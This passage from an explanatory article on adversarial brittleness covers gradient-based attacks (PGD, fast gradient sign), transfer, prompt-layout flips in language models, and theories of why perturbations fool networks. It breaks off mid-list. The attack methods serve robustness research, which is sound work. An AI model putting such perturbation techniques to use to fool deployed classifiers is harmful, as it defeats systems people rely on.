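# Adversarial brittleness as evidence about the internal structure of neural networks

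## What an output flip is and four ways to read it

Adversarial brittleness is the tendency of a neural network to change its answer when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using examples. Brittleness worries security researchers because attackers can exploit it. It is also evidence about the internal structure a network develops in training, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. The basic observation is an output flip, in which a model gives different answers to two nearly identical inputs.

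Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each one. After they added the patterns, AlexNet labelled every photograph in the paper's randomly chosen examples an ostrich. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two brightness steps in an ordinary digital image and hardly visible to people. AlexNet's strong response to these patterns might reflect a real regularity in ostrich photographs that people overlook, or a flaw that has nothing to do with ostriches.

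*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports a flip in text that depends on the prompt's layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, was asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. When the question was placed between the labels "Q:" and "A:", the model chose 9.11 on all 1,000 runs. When the same question was written as a plain line ending in "Answer:", it chose 9.8 on all 1,000. The model took its most probable word at every step, so the 1,000 runs are closer to one observation than to 1,000. It compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both layouts, which rules out the explanations that it cannot compare decimals or that the first layout always causes errors. Apparently the network contains a computation that yields the right answer, and the layout affects whether that computation determines the output.

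The ostrich examples are searched flips, made by optimising the input against the model, while the 9.11 error is a found flip, which turned up without a search. A search finds the worst input in a neighbourhood, so it proves that a weak spot exists there but gives little evidence of how often ordinary use would hit one.

### Layers, logits and distances

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's output. A language model works the same way, with one logit for every word or word-piece that could come next.

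The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. If a model's output flips between two inputs, a boundary lies somewhere between them. An attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find a boundary nearby. The loss is a number that is large when the network does badly on an input, and the gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each input number. The attacker uses these slopes to change the pixels so that the loss rises, whereas training uses slopes with respect to the weights to lower it.

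"Near-identical" needs a measure. For images there are two common ones:

- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two changes differently. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason to care about L-infinity in particular. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

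Text has no such measure of distance. Two questions count as near-identical if they mean the same thing, and somebody has to check that they do. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, passed machine-written paraphrases through two automatic filters and then had people judge about 1,250 pairs. The judges agreed that the questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a few per cent of apparent flips could come from a changed question. A third approach is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in one detail the experimenter has chosen.

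### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ and $O(x)$ the correct answer, in practice what people would say. Start from an input the model gets right, so $f(x) = O(x)$, and fix a distance limit $\varepsilon$. A second input $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x), \qquad O(x') = O(x).$$

The difference $x' - x$ is the adversarial perturbation. Researchers usually check the first two conditions and assume the third, because asking people to label every perturbed image is expensive.

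The literature has no single definition of an output flip. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions in use. One requires only that the prediction change. Another compares the new prediction with the correct answer for the original input. The strictest compares it with the correct answer for the perturbed input, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out researchers usually cannot measure because the perturbed inputs are unlabelled. The three definitions are equivalent when the model's original prediction is correct and the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Otherwise, the same pair of inputs can count as a flip under one definition but not another.

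The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the benchmark attack. For an L-infinity limit it goes like this:

1. Choose the limit $\varepsilon$ and a smaller step size $\alpha$. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Run the network and compute the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$.
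3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
4. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project back: return any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the limit, and keep all pixels within the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

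In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and a pixel starts at its original value of 0.50. If its slope stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, where the projection holds it. To force a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich", the attacker instead lowers the loss for that answer. The fast gradient sign method, an older method from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. It flipped GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with a per-pixel change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

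Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. An adversarial example may still exist when PGD fails to find one. The perturbations PGD found were about as far apart as random points would be. A single image therefore has many different perturbations that flip the model's output, and what a researcher learns from one may not hold for the others.

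Some perturbations made to fool one network also fool separately trained networks that the attacker never used. This is called transfer.

### When a flip is the right response

A flip is correct when the right answer differs between the two inputs, and a model that gives the same output for both has made an error. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 minimal pairs about everyday choices. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes an unstated obstacle (a couch is too heavy to carry) and reverses the action that human raters prefer, so the model's output should flip. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the obstacle was present, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it still chose that action when the obstacle was removed.

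A network shows excessive invariance when its output doesn't flip even though the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards as well as forwards. Its final activations consist of the logits and a remainder that classification doesn't use. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary network.

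The two failures are linked because numerical distance between images is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits by hand, staying within that limit, to try to change what people saw. On those images the classifier agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but it required the classifier to keep its original answer even when people now saw a different digit.

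A better distance measure could fix this in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the original task. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, a classifier could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

A chatbot's output flips when it drops its answer after a user objects, whether that answer was right or wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, note that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations together. We therefore need to know the correct answers before we can use any flip rate as evidence about brittleness.

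### Four readings

Suppose a flip really is an error, with the correct answer unchanged. There are four main accounts of what it exploits.

According to the **feature reading**, the flip exploits a predictive pattern the network learned from the data. A feature here is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain many non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with features such as ears and tails. On this reading, the ostrich pattern resembles something that occurs in real ostrich photographs.

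On the **irregularity reading**, the flip results from an accident of one training run and carries no information about the data. Random starting weights, a limited sample or mislabelled examples could each cause such an irregularity in the decision boundary. Behaviour with such causes is a training artefact, a narrower term than the philosopher Cameron Buckner's "artefact".

The **interference reading** attributes the weakness to how networks store features. Networks often hold more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096 numbers. A perturbation can change many unrelated features slightly, and because of the overlaps,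 these changes add up to a large shift towards a wrong answer.

The **mechanism reading** is that a flip marks the point where an identifiable internal computation switches from one result to another. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for such points in three language models that got school mathematics problems wrong after a change of names or number format. Copying internal activations from the successful run restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. So the reading may fit one model's flips much better than another's, at least at the level of detail they examined.

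All four readings can apply to one network. They are partly about different things: where a sensitivity came from, how the network stores it, and where it takes effect. A network could learn a brittle fur texture from its data, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, and act on it in one identifiable component. Three readings would then be true of the same flip. Only the feature and irregularity readings contradict each other about a single flip, and even they can both hold for different flips in one network. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, citing adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed to avoid exploiting non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary. They observe that an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

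### What would tell them apart

Part of the evidence comes from looking inside networks, mostly with three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as which of two numbers is larger, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the original network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Comparing the active features before and after a flip suggests what changed, if the dictionary matches the units the original network uses.

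Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match the first run's. If it does, that activation was enough to produce that answer, at least in that context.

The readings make different predictions about what such tools, and simpler experiments on whole networks, should find.

| Observation | Feature reading | Irregularity reading | Interference reading | Mechanism reading |
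|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another network | Common when both learned from similar data | Little better than random noise of equal size | Common when both networks arrange their features alike | Only if the other network has the same computation |
| A new network learns from the perturbations alone | Yes, and it does well on ordinary test inputs | No | Unclear: overlap carries no label information, but the perturbation may add some real evidence for the wrong class | No general prediction |
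| Agreement across training runs | High, given the same data | Low | High where the data force one arrangement, low where they leave it free | High only if each run builds the same computation |
| Internal trace | Features that normally signal the wrong class become active | No recognisable pattern | Many unrelated features shift, each in proportion to its overlap | The two runs part at a definable component |
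| Intervening | Removing the pattern stops the flip and costs some accuracy | Retraining from a new random start removes the flip | Reducing the overlap stops the flip | Patching that component carries the answer across, in both directions |

Some of the predictions in the table are firmer than others. The mechanism reading makes a definite prediction about patching but almost none about transfer, so high transfer gives it little support.

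The rule for using the table is that an observation favours one reading over another only if it is more probable under the first. For two rival explanations $A$ and $B$ of some flip, and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Evidence changes the odds only through the middle fraction. Every reading predicts that flips exist, so for that observation the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Huang and Zhang's finding that pushback has several times more effect on items near a model's decision boundary also barely changes the odds, because any account of flips would predict it.

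This rule is easy to break without noticing. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and a model correctly recommends driving. A model that registered that the car has to be there would give this answer, but so would a model that always recommends driving. The answer is about equally probable in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of model gave it. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish them, because the car no longer has to be there.

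The rule first helps distinguish the four readings when perturbations transfer, meaning that those made for one network also flip another's output. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a separate network on each. They then made the smallest perturbations that would flip one network's output on every test digit, and tested the other network on the altered digits. It misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

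The two networks shared no training images, so 43% would be very hard to explain if those perturbations exploited only accidents of one training run. This weakens the irregularity reading as a complete account. However, about 94% of the perturbations at the smallest size failed to fool the second network, so much of what a minimal search finds may well be peculiar to the network it was run on. The result does little to distinguish the feature reading from the interference reading, because under both, networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses. The best test in the table for separating them is whether a fresh network can learn anything about real images from the perturbations alone.

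## Theories that predict flips from geometry and training

Some theories come close to concluding, from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces alone, that every classifier must have adversarial examples. If that were true, finding one would reveal nothing about the network it came from. Other theories attribute flips to the data or the training method. If they are right, a flip's direction, its size and whether it transfers to other networks can reveal more.

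### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are brittle because they behave too much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results into a score, $w \cdot x + b$, whose sign determines the answer. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score the most by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from inputs with positive weights and adding $\varepsilon$ to inputs with negative weights. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$.

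A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02 and each input may change by 8/255, about 0.031. The shift in the score is

$$\text{aligned signs: } 3072 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.93, \qquad \text{random signs: } \sqrt{3072} \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.035.$$

The second figure is a typical size, because random changes mostly cancel. The aligned perturbation lowers an image's score from 1.5 to −0.43 and flips its classification, while random noise of the same size per pixel leaves the score at about 1.5. Cancellation also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86–90% of adversarial digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

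For a linear classifier, the direction of a flip is very informative because the perturbation reveals the signs of the weights. The same perturbation should work on many images and on any other classifier with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a much less linear network, whose units respond only near a learned centre, matched the deep network 54.3% of the time. Deep networks apparently behave partly like a linear classifier trained on the same data.

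Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean score also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to it. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them were equally visible. They also created a task with no adversarial examples, in which the left half of each image is noise and the right half is either black or white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, and the only efficient way to flip its answer is to change the color of the right half, which also changes the correct answer.

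So linearity and high dimension aren't enough to cause a flip. In the worked example, the flip also depended on the clean score being only 1.5, though weights of that size could produce a much larger one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that such small scores are very likely in high dimensions if the weights point in a random direction. Trained weights don't point in a random direction, so how far the argument applies to them depends on the data.

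Some evidence also counts against taking the linear account literally. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its perturbed version lie in different regions, whereas they should usually lie in the same one if linearity explained adversarial examples. It also found that a step along the gradient's signs crosses more regions than a random step. Small effects can still add up across regions if the slopes mostly keep their signs, but the perturbation then no longer simply reflects one set of weights.

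### Errors are close to everything in high dimensions

Concentration of measure is the tendency of high-dimensional spaces to place almost every point close to any set that isn't very small. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked out what this implies for an artificial task. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which. If it is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

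$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of 0.1% gives 0.14. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart. Errors are furthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole, but in 500 dimensions even a 1% cap extends almost to the equator, where most of the surface is.

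Three quite different networks came close to this limit. Another network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. These errors lay on the spheres, so they were possible data points.

On this task, a nearby error shows only that the error rate isn't zero, but its direction can show what is wrong with the network. One simple network had a decision boundary fixed by 500 coefficients, which all had to lie between 0.59 and 1 to avoid all errors. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside that range, but their effects cancelled so well that Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$. An attack on the inner sphere succeeds by moving along axes whose coefficients are too large, so it would expose a defect that no accuracy test could detect. With unlimited training data, the same network got all 500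 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

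$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

$U_c$ is the class's highest probability density, and it equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case the probability at $\varepsilon = 1$ is 99.97% for any classifier.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Recognizable images are far from evenly spread. Suppose the images of some class have 784 pixels and use only half of each pixel's range. Even this mild restriction makes $U_c$ equal to $2^{784}$, roughly $10^{236}$, and the formula then gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 9.3. Gilmer and colleagues found that an ordinary network for handwritten digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3, far below that threshold.

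They also tested whether geometry forces digit classifiers to be brittle by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. The network with errors at 1.3 had an error rate of 0.7%, so a classifier of similar accuracy could in principle be about five times as robust. People also read slightly perturbed images correctly, which contradicts any claim that all classifiers must fail on them.

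The limit on robustness seems to depend more on the variety of the images than on the number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues proved that when digits are enlarged by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels, the limit grows in exact proportion to the L2 size of the image. This fits what Tanay and Griffin observed with their enlarged digits. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to about the same number of inputs, even after training on adversarial perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the distance measure and the strength of the attack. Their guarantee for the cube is particularly weak for L-infinity distance, which many attacks use.

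One version of the argument needs no assumptions about how images are distributed, because the experimenter chooses the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the geometry to the points produced by adding Gaussian noise to an image. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input makes a classifier wrong 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. With 3,072 inputs, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. Someone who already knows the error rate in noise therefore learns little from finding an adversarial example, unless it is much closer than that rate implies.

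*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves, again using geometry, that flips exist in various image networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the existence of a flip is not by itself evidence of something learned.

### Boundaries close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance without changing how ordinary images are classified, because almost none of them lie far out in that direction. But the tilt brings the boundary closer to all of them. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but cuts a typical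 point's distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle, or tilt, between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. Some tilt can improve accuracy if a low-variance direction helps to separate the classes. Further tilt comes from overfitting the training examples and only makes the classifier more fragile. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduces this excess tilt.

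This distinction matches the disagreement between the feature and irregularity readings. Useful tilt exploits a non-robust feature, in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, while excess tilt is an accident of the training sample. Both produce tiny perturbations, so we can't distinguish them by the size of the perturbation. Training a second classifier on fresh data should help, since only useful tilt would be expected to reappear in the same direction. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so the account is an analogy for deep networks.

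*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a geometric explanation of flips in deep networks. Natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A short step off the surface therefore crosses the boundary, and it looks like noise because it doesn't point towards real images of the other class.

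In two- and three-dimensional examples, plots show both phases clearly. For real images, Shamir and colleagues had to estimate the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured how much longer each perturbation was than its component along the surface, and compared this with the ratio expected for a random direction:

| Images | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Ratio expected for random directions | Distance needed when the attack stays on the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack |
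|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 times |

The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so is almost any direction when the surface has so few dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where they were closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. The last column shows that attacks confined to the surface had to go several times further, but this adds little independent support for the dimpled model. If a network is roughly linear over such short distances, that multiple should about equal the ratio in the first column, and it does. Both measurements are consistent with that model, but also with a gradient that has no special tendency to point off the surface.

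The sphere experiments also show that adversarial examples can occur on the data surface itself, so dimples can't be the whole explanation. Where the model does apply, the small component of a perturbation along the surface reveals more about what distinguishes the classes than the rest of the perturbation, which reveals little. When an attack changed a classification from 8 to 2, this component darkened the parts of the 8's loops that would have to be removed to make a 2. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem, though they hope the shared shape of the image surface will explain it.

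### Gradient descent can pass over robust networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that in one setting, training ends at a brittle network even though a robust one exists. They study two-layer networks that sort examples into two classes, with training examples that point in nearly perpendicular directions.

Their simplest example has $d$ inputs and $d$ training examples, each a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ along its own axis. Half belong to each class. One solution gives every example its own neuron and sets the neuron's threshold so high that the other examples stay far below it. Flipping this network's output requires a perturbation of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, which is about 28 when $d$ is 3,072. A second solution halves the weights and removes the thresholds. It gives the same scores on all the training examples, but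 each example is exactly at the point where every other neuron starts to respond. A perturbation of length 2.8 pushes the 1,536 neurons of the opposite class slightly past that point. Each neuron shifts the score by only 0.0013, but together they shift it by 2, from 1 to −1.

Training favours the second kind of solution because its weights are smaller. Earlier work showed that once gradient descent with very small steps classifies all the training examples correctly, it moves towards a network that meets the conditions for fitting them with the smallest possible weights. This tendency is called an implicit bias because the loss has no term that rewards small weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that in their setting every network meeting those conditions is brittle, whatever its width or starting weights.

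The proof also identifies the perturbation. It points along the sum of the training examples in one class minus the sum of those in the other:

$$z \propto \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad y_i = \pm 1.$$

The same vector, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the network's classification of every training example. The vector depends only on the training data, so it provably transfers to every other two-layer network that this kind of training could produce from that data.

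Vardi and colleagues assigned labels at random, so their networks could only memorise the examples. One small perturbation still flipped the networks' outputs on nearly all of those examples. Transfer between networks with the same training data therefore doesn't show that they learned a pattern that holds for new data. The same limit applies to a result from Goodfellow and colleagues, who averaged the outputs of twelve digit-recognition networks that differed only in their random choices during training. Perturbations made for just one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. This is strong evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from accidents of the starting weights, but it could still come from accidents of the training set that all twelve shared.

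The theorem covers only two-layer networks and flips of training examples, and for random data it requires that the number of examples be no larger than about the square root of the number of input dimensions. Experiments with well over that many examples gave similar results, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The bias also depends on the training objective. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that when a linear classifier is trained on worst-case perturbed inputs, gradient descent moves towards the weights with the widest margin after perturbation. The brittleness Vardi and colleagues describe comes from combining gradient descent with an objective that ignores perturbations.

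### How many parameters smoothness takes

A network might also be brittle because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, and its squared error is lower than the label noise $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\delta$. Fitting this closely means memorising some of the noise. Up to logarithmic factors, the law is

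$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging gives the law. With 3,072 input dimensions, a model with one parameter per example must have a slope of order 55 somewhere, while a model with 3,072 parameters per example could keep its slope near 1.

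Bubeck and Sellke compare their result with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. They estimate that a robust digit classifier needs one to ten million parameters, using an effective dimension of 15 to 150 because digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. In earlier experiments, Mądry and colleagues found robust digit classifiers with about 200,000 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke use the same reasoning to estimate 10 to 100 billion.

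The law assumes noisy labels, weights of limited size, and inputs whose distribution has the concentration property described above. Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions:

- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations. This can't extend to all deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law.
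- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) obtains the same bound for some distributions with more extreme values than the original law allowed, under an extra condition on the capacity of the model.
- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption, at a high price. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews these results, gives the bound for arbitrary bounded data as of order $n^{1/d}$. For 60,000 digits with 784 pixels that is about 1.01, so it rules out almost nothing.

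The result therefore depends mostly on the structure of the data, as it did in the inevitability theorems. The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which needn't be near a typical image. Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. The robust network in Vardi and colleagues' proof has about $nd$ parameters, as the law would suggest, yet training doesn't reach it however wide the network is. We should thus roughly expect a flip in a small network that has memorised noisy labels, while a flip in a very large network needs further explanation. One of Nakkiran's constructions also uses label noise. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that overlap between features inside a network is another way for small effects to add up.

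### Which properties of a flip remain evidence

| Explanation | Direction | Size | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Shows the signs of the weights | Shows how large the score is relative to the weights | Expected if networks learn similar weights |
| Concentration of measure | No prediction | Informative if far below the geometric limit | No prediction |
| Boundary tilting | Points along a low-variance direction, useful or overfitted | Shows how far the boundary tilts | Expected for useful directions |
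| Dimpled manifold | Mostly off the image surface | Shows how shallow the dimples are | Unexplained |
| Implicit bias | Combines the training examples | Depends on how many examples lie at the margin | Proved for networks with the same training data |
| Law of robustness | No prediction | Sets a minimum for the steepest slope | No prediction |

Under all these theories, the existence of a flip is weak evidence about a network's internal structure. It is no evidence at all where the assumptions behind concentration of measure hold, and the results on random networks make it a poor sign of learning even where they don't. The size of the perturbation that causes the flip is stronger evidence when there is a limit to compare it with. The digit network made errors at a perturbation size of 1.3, although geometry would have allowed it to withstand 6.59, so most of its brittleness must come from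 its training or design.

Transfer is the most useful of the three, provided the networks trained on different examples. If labels are random, two separate training sets give unrelated sums, so a perturbation built from one set's sum should have little effect on a network trained on the other set. Yet the larger perturbations transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks, which trained on separate halves of the data. The common cause must be something that both halves of the data contain or both networks' designs impose.

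## Experiments that train new networks on the perturbations

If perturbations transfer because networks learn the same patterns from their data, a new network should be able to learn those patterns from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on images whose labels matched only the perturbations. Other researchers responded with their own experiments, many of them in a discussion the online journal *Distill* ran in August 2019, and replications have continued into 2026.

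### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset, and then distinguish three properties:

- A feature is **ρ-useful** if it correlates with the label: $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$, with $\rho > 0$.
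- It is **γ-robustly useful** if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for every image: $\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

For a feature that only weights and adds the inputs, the effect of an attack is easy to calculate. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$ gives

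$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{s},$$

where $a$ lists the weights and $s$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. A feature that uses a low-variance direction has a small $s$, so even a tiny attack costs it a lot. These are the directions along which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt.

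An artificial task with two independent inputs shows why training would pick up such a feature. The coarse input averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1. The fine input follows the same pattern at a tenth of the scale. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. If an attacker can shift an input by 0.2, the coarse input's correlation falls to 0.57, but the fine input's falls to −0.71. The best classifier uses both inputs and gets 92% of ordinary examples right, compared with 84% for the coarse input alone. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore favours the classifier that uses both, even though its reliance on the fine input makes it brittle.

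### Images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, the source network, on the real training images.
2. For each image $x$ of class $y$, pick a target class $t$.
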